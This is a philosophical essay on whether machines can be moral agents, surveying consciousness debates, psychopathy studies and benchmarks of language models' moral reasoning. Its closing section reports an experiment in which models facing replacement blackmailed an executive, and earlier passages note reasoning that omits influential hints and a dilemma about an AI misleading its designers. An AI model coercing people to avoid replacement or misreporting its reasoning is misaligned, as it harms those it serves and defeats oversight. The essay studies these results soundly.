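Müller and Cannon (2021), in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, use this point against the standard argument that superintelligence threatens humanity. The argument's premises are that superintelligent AI would escape human control and that it could have any goal. They think the first premise concerns general intelligence, like ours but greater, while the second is plausible only if intelligence means skill at reaching a given goal. People can ask whether their goals are worth having and sometimes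 change them. A being that surpassed us in nearly everything should be able to do this too, and to recognize that a goal such as making paperclips isn't worth so much trouble.

Dung replies that being able to revise a goal is different from having a motive to do so. Suppose the robot wants only to maximise the number of punctual deliveries. It predicts that it will make 80 of its next 100 deliveries on time if it starts caring about promises, and 95 if it keeps its present goal. Because it judges the change by its present goal, it has no motive to make it.

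Humans change their goals, so Dung has to explain why we are different. He suggests that our most basic goals may be drives such as hunger, which we never revise. This isn't very convincing, since hunger strikers refuse food for a cause, though they may only be overriding the drive without revising it. He also suggests that engineers set the goals of many AI systems separately from their abilities. In reinforcement learning, a system learns to get as much reward as possible, and people can choose almost anything to reward. Some programs have learned to drive a video-game vehicle in endless circles because doing so scored points.

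This supports orthogonality for systems that learn in this way, but trained systems can also acquire goals that were only correlated with reward during training. Goals and abilities may also not be completely separate. Peter Railton has argued that learning to respond to evidence and learning to respond to moral considerations may depend on each other. Language models learn a great deal about the world from text in which people praise, blame and apologise. Dung leaves open whether training for a wide range of difficult real-world tasks would work with every possible goal.

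Another argument for a moral superintelligence relies on internalism. *Bostrom on Superintelligence 1* (2014) calls it the "motivating belief" objection, and Dung discusses a version from Olle Häggström:

1. There are objective moral truths that a superintelligence could discover.
2. Anyone who sincerely judges that they ought to do something is motivated to do it.
3. So a superintelligence would be motivated to do what it ought to do.

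Dung replies that the second premise is about what we should call a moral judgement and doesn't predict what a machine will do. Strong internalists can accept that a superintelligence might say "killing is wrong" and then turn everyone into paperclips. They can say that it never sincerely judged that killing was wrong, but Dung remarks that this is not comforting. The objection to Korsgaard was similar. If we define "agent" or "judgement" to include moral concern, we can't assume that an intelligent machine will be an agent or make judgements in that sense.

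### Arguments that would convince any mind

In *No Universally Compelling Arguments*, Yudkowsky suggests more generally that, for every argument, at least one possible mind would reject it. He reasons that about two to the power of a trillion minds could be specified in a trillion bits or fewer, so a claim about all of them has that many chances to be false.

The number of these minds alone proves little, because some claims are true of all of them by definition, however many there are. For example, none of them needs a trillion and one bits. Yudkowsky also gives a better argument for his view that "compulsion is not a property of arguments; it is a property of minds". Suppose a transistor in some mind outputs +3 volts when the mind accepts an argument. We could build an almost identical mind with a little grey man under the transistor, who climbs out at that moment and changes the output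 to −3 volts. No argument can prevent this, because an argument can affect a machine only through the machine's own parts.

The grey man interfered before the mind could respond, so we can't conclude that the mind understood the argument and rejected it. Wright suggested that someone who never drew conclusions from "if" sentences wouldn't understand the word "if", and an internalist can say the same about "ought". Yudkowsky therefore shows that for any argument, some possible mind wouldn't accept it, but not that a mind could completely understand a moral argument and remain unmoved. Externalists believe such a mind is possible, and strong internalists deny it.

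Yudkowsky also doesn't show that morality is a matter of opinion. *No Universally Compelling Arguments in Math or Science* points out that his reasoning applies equally to mathematics and physics. In Yudkowsky's own example, someone draws four red balls and one white ball from a barrel. A mind with ordinary starting assumptions might conclude that the next ball has a 5/7 chance of being red. Another mind could follow the same laws of probability from different assumptions and conclude that the chance is 2/7. The second mind's existence doesn't make the contents of the barrel a matter of opinion.

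The dispatcher's argument can therefore be a good one even if a robot with no concern for promises drives past the clinic. To make the robot respond, the engineers would have to change how it works, by training or rewiring it. Sending the message again wouldn't be enough, because nothing in the robot would respond to it as a reason.

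## Does being a moral agent require consciousness, feeling or freedom?

Suppose the engineers rebuild the robot so that it can explain why it should keep its promise to the clinic, changes its plans when the clinic releases it from that promise, and apologises when it is late. Many philosophers would still deny that it is a moral agent, meaning a being that can act for moral reasons and whose acts we can judge morally. They think it would also have to be conscious, have emotions, or be free.

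### Moral zombies

In the philosophy of mind, a zombie is an imaginary creature that is physically identical to a person but has no experiences. It screams and pulls its hand off a hot stove, but nothing hurts. Véliz (2021), in *Moral zombies*, asks whether such a creature could be a moral agent. It would give to charity and betray its friends just as people do, but without ever feeling pity or guilt. Véliz concludes that it couldn't be one, and neither could an algorithm, which resembles a zombie in some of the jobs it does. Her argument is roughly this:

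1. To act for a moral reason, an agent has to care about something because it understands why it matters morally.
2. Nobody can understand what it means to hurt someone without having felt pain.
3. A being that feels nothing can't care about anything either. Its "values" are only items on a list, perhaps with numbers to rank them.
4. So a being that feels nothing can't act for moral reasons.

Suppose the robot rolls onto a nurse's foot and moves when she says it hurts. Véliz doubts that a zombie in the robot's place would be responding to the reason the nurse gave, since it has never felt pain. She thinks that, for an algorithm, such facts are only instructions.

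Véliz doesn't require people to have felt every kind of pain. Someone who has never given birth can sympathise with a woman in labour, because they know enough about pain to imagine hers. If Véliz is right, and Lerchner is right that running a program can't produce consciousness, no program could make a machine a moral agent.

### Four capacities

Semler (2025), in *Moral Agency without Consciousness*, argues that a moral agent needs four main capacities and that none of them requires experience:

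- acting intentionally, because of beliefs, desires and intentions;
- having moral concepts, such as *wrong*;
- responding to moral reasons;
- understanding why acts are right or wrong.

A moral agent needs what philosophers call access consciousness, which means that information is available for reasoning and memory, but a philosophical zombie, which has no subjective experience, has that too.

Semler argues that action doesn't require experience, since people often drive without being aware of every press of the brake. Believing that Switzerland is a country doesn't feel like anything either. Desires are a harder case because wanting something often involves a feeling. But Semler gives the example of Thea, who wants a marker to write on a whiteboard. She can want it without feeling anything.

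But Thea is a conscious person, so her case shows only that someone with feelings can have a desire without feeling it. It doesn't show that a being with no feelings could have desires. Semler's better argument relies on the popular theory that a desire is whatever combines with beliefs to produce action. If that theory is right, the robot's utilities might count as desires, whether or not the robot is conscious.

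The case for moral concepts is stronger. We can have the concept of sandpaper without having touched any. Part of the concept of pain seems to come from feeling it, but we also think about pain from the outside whenever we think about someone else's. A robot with only this outside view could know that people try to avoid pain, that pain changes how they behave, and that causing it is bad. Semler thinks this is enough for the robot to know its obligations.

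The philosopher Raffaele Rodogno disagrees, arguing that a blind woman who identifies colours with a device, like the woman in Smith's example, can't fully grasp how colours are connected with moods. In the same way, a being without moral emotions would miss part of what "wrong" means. Semler replies that the woman could learn that blue calms people, and even why. She lacks some knowledge about colours, but nobody knows everything about a concept they have.

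Semler divides responding to moral reasons into three abilities. If the robot's quickest route would injure a pedestrian, it has to notice the pedestrian, count the likely injury as a reason against that route, and choose differently if the pedestrian moves away. Véliz says that people also "feel the pull" of such reasons. Semler accepts that feelings usually help us but denies that they are necessary, and points out that fear and self-interest can lead us to the wrong decision. Responding to moral reasons seems the easiest of the four capacities to separate from experience, because it mostly concerns what the robot would do in different situations.

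Moral understanding is the hardest case. The abilities on Hills's list, such as explaining a verdict and applying the explanation to a new case, don't seem to require experience. Semler adds that experience doesn't guarantee understanding, since a woman who has sometimes been sad may not understand depression. We also don't need to know what pain is like for an octopus to see that hurting one is wrong.

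Semler admits that the people in these examples all have some experience to start from, so the claim that a being with no experience could understand morality is partly speculative. Semler therefore asks defenders of the consciousness requirement to explain why it isn't enough to know that pain is bad, and how having felt pain helps us understand the rest of morality.

Véliz could answer the first question by saying that the robot, like the student who knows that all blickets are wugs, can draw conclusions from "pain is bad" without knowing what pain is. The second question is harder for her, because breaking the promise to the clinic may be wrong even if nobody suffers, and it isn't clear how having felt pain would help anyone see why.

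No test of behaviour could settle the dispute about zombies, because a zombie by definition behaves exactly as we do. It has moral understanding if that is just a set of abilities, but not if moral understanding includes knowing what suffering is like. Real machines aren't perfect copies of people, though, so we can look for mistakes that experience would have prevented. For example, Véliz imagines a programmer who tells an algorithm not to make people cry, a rule that would wrongly forbid vaccinating children. This is a good objection to crude rules, but it doesn't show that only a being with feelings could do better.

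### Is moral judgement based on emotion?

A being could be conscious without having emotions. It might see colours and hear music without ever minding what happened. Sentimentalists, who often follow David Hume, would say it still couldn't make moral judgements, because these depend on emotions such as guilt, anger and sympathy.

One argument for this view is that beliefs alone don't move us to act. Two people may both know that people at the clinic are waiting, but only the one who cares will hurry. Another argument starts from Gibbard's suggestion that to call an act wrong is to say that guilt and anger would be fitting. If he is right, someone who didn't understand guilt or anger wouldn't understand "wrong".

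In reply to the first argument, Semler says that people sometimes do the right thing because it is right, not because they expect to feel good, and that a being without feelings could still want other people's lives to go well. Hume's followers can accept that good people don't act for the sake of pleasure, but many would deny that a being without feelings could want anything, which returns us to the question about Thea's marker. The second argument doesn't rule out a being that knows when guilt is fitting but never feels it.

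Psychopaths seem to offer a way to test sentimentalism. Psychopathy is a personality disorder that involves callousness, manipulation and a lack of empathy. If moral judgement depends on emotion, psychopaths should be bad at it.

Psychologists have often tested this with a task first designed for children. Levy (2013), in *Psychopaths and blame*, explains that children as young as three distinguish conventional rules, such as not talking in class, from moral rules, such as not pulling someone's hair. They think talking in class would be fine if the teacher allowed it, but that pulling someone's hair would still be wrong.

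In 1995 James Blair gave this task to ten psychopaths and ten other men, all held in secure hospitals. The other men distinguished between the two kinds of rule, but the psychopaths didn't. Blair proposed that psychopaths don't respond to other people's distress and so never learn what makes hitting different from talking in class.

But the psychopaths said that breaking any rule was wrong, whoever allowed it. We might have expected the opposite mistake, that they would say hitting was fine if the teacher allowed it. Blair suggested that they were trying to seem reformed so that they would be released. Levy notes that we could also read the result as showing that psychopaths treat every rule as a moral one.

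Aharoni and colleagues (2012), in *Can psychopathic offenders discern moral wrongs?*, tried to remove the incentive to look reformed. They gave 109 prisoners, whose levels of psychopathy varied widely, 16 descriptions of people breaking rules. They told the prisoners that half of the acts would be wrong even if no rule forbade them, and asked them to pick out which, so the prisoners couldn't call every act wrong. Total psychopathy scores didn't predict how well the prisoners did, although some specific traits and IQ did. The researchers concluded that there wasn't enough evidence to say that psychopaths can't know what is morally wrong.

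Levy objects that this version asked prisoners to predict what most people would call wrong, whereas Blair had asked for their own opinions. An anthropologist could predict what a community would call wrong without agreeing with any of it, and so could the program that predicts the townspeople's moral judgements. Telling the prisoners that exactly half the acts belonged in each group also made the task easier. Levy adds that prisoners with the emotional traits of psychopathy in particular did do worse, as Blair's theory would predict.

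Later research has not shown a clear deficit. Larsen cites a 2018 meta-analysis of 23 studies with 4,376 people, which found that any differences in psychopaths' moral judgements and values were "by no means robust". *Beyond Trolleyology*, a review of research on moral dilemmas, describes a study that addresses Levy's objection more directly. Researchers asked some American online workers whether they personally found an act acceptable, and others whether society would find it acceptable. The results suggest that psychopathy affects both people's own standards and their knowledge of society's.

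To find out whether psychopaths make moral judgements, we would need to ask for their own views when they have nothing to gain, then ask for their reasons and vary the details of the case. Even a clear answer would tell us little about machines. If psychopaths don't make moral judgements, this might be only because people need empathy to learn morality in childhood, and a machine might learn it another way. If they do, emotion might still be necessary, because psychopaths have some emotions.

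Semler discusses Elisa Aaltola's view that psychopaths are good at working out what others feel but don't share the feeling, while autistic people share it but find it harder to work out. Aaltola concludes that moral agency depends on sharing feelings. Semler replies that psychopaths may just be bad moral agents, and that their trouble controlling their own behaviour might explain as much as their lack of shared feeling does.

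### Intentions that come from freedom

Deborah Johnson argued in 2006 that computers are moral entities but not moral agents. She accepted that a computer's internal states can cause its behaviour, and that this behaviour can help or harm people. But she thought that action also requires an intention to act, and that such intentions arise from an agent's freedom, which computers don't have. She still distinguished computers from rocks, because people design computers for a purpose. So when the robot delivers medicine, it carries out the engineers' intentions as well as the dispatcher's.

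The strength of this argument depends on what freedom means. If an act is free only when nothing in the past determined it, people may not be free either. We could also make the robot's choices undetermined by connecting its planner to a source of random noise, but this would only make it erratic.

Compatibilists think that a free act can have causes. On one common version of this view, an agent is free if it acts on its own reasons and would have acted differently if it had recognised better ones. The third of Semler's abilities, choosing differently when the reasons change, is this kind of freedom, and a machine could have it.

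Véliz doubts that algorithms have even this much. She says that we can only program an algorithm, not persuade it with good reasons, and that a killer robot can't think about what it has done and become a pacifist. She accepts that genes and culture program people too, but thinks that feelings help us change the program, as when an unhappy person gives up the religion they grew up with. A message can change what a language model does, but this is persuasion only if the model responds to the reason in the message.

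It may also matter that someone chose the robot's values. Derk Pereboom imagines that neuroscientists program a man called Plum at birth to reason selfishly, and as a result he later kills someone. Plum acts on his own desires and can respond to reasons, but many people hesitate to blame him. Pereboom then asks how Plum differs from an ordinary man whose genes and upbringing had the same effect. If the only difference is that someone planned Plum's selfishness, we should either blame both men or excuse both. The same would then apply to a robot otherwise like them.

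### Weapons and right reasons

Purves, Jenkins and Strawser (2015) argue that autonomous weapons can't act for the right reasons. Their first objection is that no list of rules can capture good moral judgement, so engineers can't program it. Semler answers that this is a problem with only one way of building machines. A trained neural network is still a program, but nobody wrote a list of moral rules for it. To rule out good moral judgement in such networks, we would have to show that no computation could produce it, which is a much bolder claim.

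Their second objection is that even a weapon that always made the right decision wouldn't make it for the right reasons, so something would be morally missing. This resembles the complaint about Kant's shopkeeper. Semler would reply that a machine could act for a moral reason if it had the relevant beliefs and desires, whether or not it was conscious.

Suppose, though, that the weapon has no beliefs or desires. Ronald Arkin has argued that unmanned weapons might behave more ethically than soldiers because they don't feel fear or frustration. In the thesis *On Artificial Moral Agency* (2025), Semler argues that handing moral decisions to present AI systems is wrong even when the results are reliable, because it replaces moral actions with mere behaviour. This is plausible for a decision to kill, but less plausible for a decision to bring oxygen to the man across town who can't breathe. He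 would surely want it from whichever courier was more reliable.

### Agents without minds

Luciano Floridi and J. W. Sanders proposed a much less demanding account in 2004. They count a system as an agent if it has three features:

- Interactivity: it and its surroundings can affect each other.
- Autonomy: it can change its own state without an outside event directly causing the change.
- Adaptability: its experience can change the rules by which it changes state.

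"On the Morality of Artificial Agents" counts an agent as a *moral* agent if its actions can cause moral good or evil. The agent needn't have a mind, and the paper calls the result "mind-less morality".

A delivery robot that learns from its journeys would easily qualify. On their account, whether a system meets the three conditions depends on how closely we observe it. They discuss a machine made of matchboxes that learns to play noughts and crosses. It follows fixed rules within a single game, but its rules change over a tournament.

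Floridi and Sanders say that an agent is accountable for any good or evil it causes, but responsible only if it also has the right intentions. They don't conclude that we should blame machines that count as moral agents. We can repair, isolate or delete a dangerous program without claiming that it meant any harm.

Véliz objects that acting without human help is no evidence of agency, since tornadoes do this too. But tornadoes don't learn from experience, so the adaptability condition probably excludes them. Her better objection is that morality involves evaluating what agents do, so a moral agent must be something we can hold responsible. We can use Floridi and Sanders's account to decide which machine to switch off, but a robot could meet all three of their conditions and still treat the promise to the clinic the same way it treats facts about the traffic.

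### Doing wrong, deserving blame and being owed concern

Véliz disagrees with Floridi and Sanders partly because "moral agent" can mean different things. Semler's thesis distinguishes beings whose acts can be morally wrong from beings that can also be responsible for them. When a person destroys someone's house, we can ask whether the act was wrong and, separately, whether the person was responsible for it, but a gust of wind that destroys a house does nothing wrong. Whether a being is owed moral concern for its own sake is a further question.

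| | Can it do wrong? | Can it deserve blame? | Do we owe it concern? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A baby | No | No | Yes |
| A psychopath | Yes | Disputed | Yes |
| The robot that reacts to the word "first" | No | No | Probably not |
| An agent like Semler's, without consciousness | Yes | Yes, according to Semler | Perhaps not |

Levy argues that psychopaths deserve less blame even if they know the rules. How much we should blame someone depends partly on what they intended. To intend the kind of harm that only a person can suffer, one has to understand what a person is. Psychopaths have trouble imagining their own past and future, and Levy thinks this prevents them from fully understanding what a person is. By the same reasoning, a robot that knew it was wrong to deliver medicine late might still deserve little blame for doing so if it did not understand that patients have lives and plans.

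Véliz worries that if we blame machines, the people who designed, bought and supervised a harmful system could use it as an excuse. She also worries that punishing the system would only be for show, because locking up a robot that values nothing takes nothing from it. Such excuses are a serious practical danger, but blaming one party doesn't have to excuse another. If a pharmacy tells a courier to drive too fast and he hits someone, the pharmacy and the courier are both to blame.

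Véliz also assumes that any moral agent is owed moral concern. Semler leaves open whether something could be a moral agent without being owed that concern. If only conscious beings are owed concern for their own sake, we could owe Semler's imagined agent no such concern and still rightly expect it to keep its promises.

Dorna Behdadi and Christian Munthe suggested in 2020 that we stop asking whether machines are moral agents, a debate they find confused and of little practical use. Instead, they would ask how far we should include machines in practices that normally assume moral agency, such as making promises and taking responsibility. Véliz replies that we ask about moral agency because it has practical consequences. If a machine isn't a moral agent, someone else has to answer for what it does.

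But different practices require different things. The clinic can sensibly rely on the robot's promises if it keeps them and notices when it has been released from one, whether or not it feels anything. Paying compensation requires money, which the pharmacy has and the robot doesn't. Resenting the robot for a broken promise makes sense only if it could have taken the promise seriously and didn't.

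## What do tests of AI systems show about moral understanding?

People ask language models whether to confront a friend or report an employer, and the models usually give sensible answers and reasons for them. In 2026 Julia Haas and colleagues, from Google DeepMind and several universities, published a roadmap in *Nature* for testing how models arrive at such answers. They distinguish moral performance, which is giving morally acceptable answers, from moral competence, which is giving them because of the considerations that make them acceptable. Joshua May, one of the philosophers involved, told the UAB Reporter (2026) that a system can perform well without understanding.

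Haas and colleagues call one of the main difficulties the facsimile problem. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) explains that we can't easily tell whether a model is reasoning about a moral question or reproducing patterns from its training data. That data probably includes every famous moral dilemma, along with what philosophers have written about it, so a model could answer those dilemmas well without reasoning about them.

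### Agreeing with people

Takemoto (2024), in *The moral machine experiment on large language models*, gave models dilemmas about whom a driverless car should spare. The choices of GPT-3.5, GPT-4, PaLM 2 and Llama 2 broadly matched people's preferences for saving humans over pets and for saving more lives. PaLM 2's and Llama 2's choices differed from people's in some respects, and the models' choices tended to be less compromising than people's.

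Correlation can overstate this kind of agreement. Suppose the townspeople rate the wrongness of three acts as 2, 4 and 6 out of 10, and a model rates them 5, 7 and 9. The two sets of ratings correlate perfectly because they rise by the same amounts, but the model rates every act three points higher. *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?* (Zhu and Lazar, 2026) cites a 2025 study by Matthew Grizzard and colleagues, which found that ChatGPT agreed only weakly with people on measures other than correlation.

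Even perfect agreement with people's verdicts would show little about whether a model has moral concepts, as we saw with the program that predicted the townspeople's verdicts. *A moral Turing test* compared answers from 30 people with answers from two versions of GPT-3.5. People are less willing to sacrifice one person to save others if they have to push the victim themselves, and the models reproduced this kind of effect. The models may respond to the same features of the case as people do, but a system that only copied human answers would also show the effect.

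Other researchers have asked people to rate models' moral explanations. Zhu and Lazar report that in a 2025 study by Danica Dillion and colleagues, a language model rivalled an expert ethicist in perceived moral expertise. May says that many people prefer an AI's moral reasoning to the reasoning in the *New York Times*'s Ethicist column.

These ratings bear on one ability on Hills's list, explaining a verdict in one's own words. They measure how good an explanation seems to a reader, so a robot that had only memorised the dispatcher's explanation might get an excellent rating. Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar complain in *Beyond Verdicts* that existing tests focus mainly on whether models match human judgements.

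### Marking the reasoning

*Discerning What Matters* (Kilov, Hendy and colleagues, 2025) proposes testing five skills: spotting the morally relevant features of a case, weighing their importance, saying what reasons they provide, combining these into a judgement, and noticing when information is missing. Most earlier tests made the first skill too easy because they used short stories that pointed out the relevant features.

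*MoReBench* (2025) is a larger test of reasoning. Fifty-three experts in moral philosophy wrote 23,018 criteria for 1,000 dilemmas. Each criterion has a weight, which is negative if the criterion describes something a good response should avoid. In one dilemma, an AI could help more people in crisis by misleading its designers. One criterion with the highest weight, 3, is that the response considers the AI's obligations to patients. Gemini 2.5 Flash didn't meet this criterion because its reasoning was mainly about the designers.

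The criteria in *MoReBench* don't favour one verdict. When experts wrote good arguments for opposite conclusions in the same 30 cases, the two sets scored about equally well. *MoReBench* therefore tests a system's understanding of the reasons for a verdict better than a comparison of verdicts does.

The final answers of 14 models averaged 72.3 out of 100 on the 500 public cases. Qwen3-235B scored highest, at 77.6, while GPT-5 scored 73.2 and Claude Opus 4.1 scored 65.5. The models satisfied 85% of the criteria about avoiding harmful advice but only 65% of those about connecting and weighing considerations logically.

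*MoReBench* also graded the reasoning that models write before they answer, and some of these scores were much lower. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 36.1 for its reasoning and 74.3 for its final answers. But companies with closed models usually release only a summary of this reasoning, so the score may be low because of what the summary left out.

Zhu and Lazar think the test underestimates models. The philosophers wrote lists of considerations, while the models wrote open-ended answers, and a good answer needn't mention everything relevant. So Zhu and Lazar also asked models to write lists for 100 of the dilemmas, and measured how much of the philosophers' lists they covered.

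| Model | Score for open-ended answer | Share of the philosophers' list covered |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 70.9 | 89.0% |
| GPT-5.4 | 68.2 | 88.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 71.9 | 83.6% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 53.5 | 86.2% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 54.4 | 81.2% |

They also argue that many of the philosophers' criteria were more specific than the benchmark's instructions allowed. GPT-5.4 proposed more general versions of 44% of the criteria, and Gemini 3.1 Pro reviewed the revisions. With the new criteria, the average score of 13 models rose from 70.9 to 89.3.

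This is good evidence that models can identify many morally relevant considerations, but weaker evidence that they understand them. Llama 3.2 3B, a very small model, covered nearly as much of the philosophers' lists as the largest models did. With the rewritten criteria, the small Gemma 3 4B scored 89.0, slightly more than Gemini 3.1 Pro. Either moral reasoning needs much less ability than most people think, or the test has become easy to pass with a general checklist of advice that fits almost any dilemma, such as considering everyone affected and being honest about uncertainty.

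Zhu and Lazar accept that their method doesn't test whether a model's recommendation follows from its own weighing of the considerations. They also note that without people's open-ended answers for comparison, we can't tell whether a score of 60 is better or worse than a human's.

### Rewording the case

A system that judges a case by its moral features should give the same verdict when only the wording changes. Vanessa Cheung, Maximilian Maier and Falk Lieder tested this in four studies published in 2025 in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*. *New research reveals hidden biases in AI's moral advice* (Dolan, 2025) reports that they compared GPT-4-turbo, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 and Llama 3.1 with 285 Americans on 13 moral dilemmas and 9 problems that set self-interest against the common good.

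In the moral dilemmas, the models favoured doing nothing more strongly than people did, whether or not acting would break a moral rule. They also tended to answer "no", which can lead to contradictions. For example, a model might answer "no" when asked whether the robot should keep its promise to the clinic, and "no" again when asked whether it should break it. The preprint *Large language models amplify human biases in moral decision-making* (2024) reports that a second study, with 474 people, found this bias towards "no" in most of the models but not in people. A third study, with 491 people, found both biases again when the models judged everyday disputes from Reddit.

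In the last study, the researchers compared versions of Llama 3.1. The version tuned to be a chatbot had both biases, while the version without this tuning had neither. So the biases probably came from training the model to give answers that people liked, and they may change with the next round of training.

Oh and Demberg (2025), in *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements*, found that even smaller changes, such as labelling the options "(A)" and "(B)" instead of "Case 1" and "Case 2", heavily affected models' answers. They conclude that earlier claims about models' moral judgements don't stand.

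Van Nuenen and Sachdeva (2026) report the largest of these experiments in *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models*. They took 2,939 disputes from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly, and used another model to rewrite each one in 11 ways. GPT-4.1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek V3 and Qwen2.5-72B then produced 129,156 verdicts on the rewritten versions.

Trivial edits to a story, such as changing the weather, altered 7.5% of the models' verdicts. This is little more than chance, because running the models again on exactly the same text altered 4–13% of verdicts. Retelling the story from another point of view, or in the first person without the forum's slang, altered 24.3%. Two reviewers checked 100 of the rewritten stories and agreed that each kept the central moral conflict of the original.

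Some of these changes may be reasonable. Most occurred in ambiguous cases, where a thoughtful person might also waver. The models blamed the narrator more when an added sentence had the narrator admit to having reacted this way before, and a record of similar behaviour is often morally relevant. The effect of the instructions is harder to justify. When the researchers changed only the format in which they asked for a verdict, the models gave the same verdict in all three formats 35.7% of the time.

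*Are Language Models Sensitive to Morally Irrelevant Distractors?* (2026) reports that adding emotional but irrelevant material to the prompt shifted models' judgements by more than 30%, even in fairly clear cases. The paper compares this to experiments in which the smell of cinnamon rolls or a noisy room seems to affect people's moral judgements. If we think people understand morality despite such effects, we can't conclude from some instability that models don't.

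These results are most relevant to whether a model follows an argument. If relabeling "Case 1" as "(A)" changes a verdict, the reasons in the case didn't determine that verdict. But Markovits's example of the man with the dog shows that someone can act for a good reason today even if something silly would have distracted him tomorrow. Instability therefore makes it less likely that a model responded to the reasons on a particular occasion, but the model may still have done so.

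### Consistency isn't enough

A model can give consistent moral verdicts without understanding anything. For example, rewording would not affect a model that answered "no" to every question about whether an act was permissible. *Consistency Is Not Validity* (2026) describes a less extreme case, in which a model was trained on moral arguments using rewards it assigned itself. Reversing the order of the options changed its verdict in 14.3% of hard cases before training and 6.6% afterwards. The trained model also gave far fewer evasive answers.

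The researchers also gave the model disputes told from each side. Its answers favored the narrator in both versions of 45.3% of the disputes before training and 44.0% after. In a quarrel between the pharmacy and the clinic, such answers would favor the pharmacy when the pharmacy described the dispute and the clinic when the clinic did. The training made the model more decisive but no better at judging who was right.

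Haas and colleagues therefore want tests that include both kinds of change. For example, lying to your husband is usually wrong, but most people make an exception for a surprise party. A competent model should change its verdict if the lie is for the party, but not if only the day of the week changes, because the day makes no moral difference. We tested the four robots at the bridge in much the same way.

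They also recommend using cases that models are unlikely to have seen, such as one about an unusual family created by artificial insemination, and asking the same question in different formats. Models have sometimes given the opposite answer when they had to write a short reply instead of choosing from a list.

Later studies have begun to build tests of this kind. *On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment* (2026) adds details to dilemmas about breaking a rule to see how each affects the model's willingness to break it. One version states what breaking the rule would achieve, such as preventing a greater loss of life, and another describes the victims' terrified screams. *A Scalable Approach to Evaluating Moral Sensitivity in LLMs* (2026) checks whether a model picks out the same moral features after irrelevant changes. This avoids using a second model to decide which features are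 correct, which would assume that the second model was already competent.

Someone still has to decide which changes are relevant. Haas and colleagues recognise that moral views vary between cultures, and suggest that writing tests for different cultures may need an international effort. A similar problem arises within a single model, because it can argue from incompatible moral positions. *MoReBench* includes 150 cases in which models have to reason according to a particular ethical theory. Their final answers averaged 77.4 for Kantian ethics and 76.0 for utilitarianism, although the two theories often conflict over what to do. A good debater can also argue for either side, which takes some understanding of moral arguments but doesn't show which of them, if any, the debater accepts.

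### Do the written reasons produce the verdict?

Models often write out their reasoning before they answer. *MoReBench* tested whether this reasoning affects the answer, using the 30 dilemmas for which experts had written arguments on both sides. Each model first reasoned for itself and made a choice. The researchers then replaced its reasoning with an expert's and asked it to choose again.

| Model | Changed its choice after an argument for the other action | Changed its choice after an argument for the same action |
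|---|---|---|
| GPT-oss-120b | 80.7% | 2.0% |
| DeepSeek-R1-0528 | 92.3% | 9.6% |

*MoReBench* concludes that models' written reasoning in moral cases is probably faithful, meaning that it reflects what produces the answer. The experiment shows that the text has a large effect, but the robot that accepts whatever the dispatcher concludes would also pass this test. An expert's argument usually makes clear which action the expert supports, so a model could adopt the conclusion and ignore the reasons. We could check this by inserting terrible arguments for the same conclusion. If the model changed its choice just as often, the quality of the reasons would have made no difference.

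A model's reasoning can also leave out something that influenced its answer. In 2025 Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic added hints to multiple-choice questions on other subjects. When a hint changed the model's answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's written reasoning mentioned the hint about 25% of the time, and DeepSeek R1's about 39%. We could try the same with moral questions by telling a model that the clinic is the pharmacy's best customer. If this made the model more likely to put the clinic first, but the model wrote only about the promise, its stated reason would be at best part of the explanation.

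*Reasoning or Rhetoric?* (2026) draws on such results to argue that a moral justification can be fluent without having caused the verdict. The psychologist Lawrence Kohlberg divided moral reasoning into stages, the highest of which appeals to general principles. The paper reports that models differ in which principles they cite but all write in the style of the highest stage, a style that is easy to learn from books.

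The order of the verdict and the explanation also matters. If a model gives its verdict before its explanation, the written explanation can't have produced the verdict. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva asked for the explanation first in one of their formats. Verdicts in the structured formats agreed with each other only 67.6% of the time.

All of this is relevant to the taking condition, or to any weaker link between premises and conclusion that replaces it. A current model's account of its own reasons is weaker evidence than a person's, because training has rewarded the model for giving explanations that people find convincing.

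### Looking inside

We could look for moral concepts in a model's neurons instead of relying on what it writes. In 2022 Patrick Schramowski and colleagues found a direction in the internal states of BERT, an early language model, that roughly separated acts people approve of from acts they condemn. They used this direction to steer another model away from producing offensive text. In 2023 Andy Zou and colleagues found directions related to morality and power in versions of Llama 2. By changing a model's activity along these directions, they increased or reduced its immoral behavior in text-based games.

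Unlike a probe's readings, these results bear on whether the model has a moral concept that affects its behavior. But a direction that separates approved acts from condemned ones might represent what people call wrong, or how unpleasant an act sounds. It might also be a parasite feature, like the false carry variable in Llama 3.1.

A more convincing experiment would use the robot's promise. Researchers would look for an internal variable that records whether a promise is still in force, and set it to "not in force" without changing the text. The model's answers should then no longer include a duty to go to the clinic first, but should still include a duty to help a patient who urgently needs medicine. Removing the variable altogether should cause mistakes about promises in general, including promises to schools. These results would be good evidence that the model uses something like the concept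 of a promise, though they wouldn't show that it cares about keeping promises.

### From judging to acting

Most moral tests record only what a model says, so they provide little evidence about whether its moral judgements move it to act. In Cheung and colleagues' experiments, models were more willing than people to recommend giving money away or helping a competitor. A model gives up nothing by recommending this, since it has no money and no competitors. About two-fifths of the dilemmas in *MoReBench* are about what an AI itself should do, but the model only has to describe its choice.

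To test whether moral reasons affect what a model does, we have to give it a task in which the right act conflicts with its goal. Anthropic did this in 2025 with 16 models from several companies. Each model managed the email of an invented firm, and the emails showed that an executive planned to replace the model and was having an affair. In the version where the executive's plans also conflicted with the model's assigned goal, Claude Opus 4 blackmailed him in 96% of runs and GPT-4.1 in 80%. Some models wrote that blackmail was unethical just before they did it.

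These models are more than a year old, and the researchers designed the story to leave few alternatives to blackmail. Newer models may behave better, and a model that detects signs of a test may behave differently in a real office. But the experiment does separate judging an act wrong from being moved by that judgment, which a written exam can't do. The models that called blackmail unethical and went ahead may resemble one of Dishaw's two fund managers, either the one who gives in to greed or the one who doesn't see that wrongness counts against an act. Or they may have had no view about blackmail and written what a desperate character in such a story would be likely to think.
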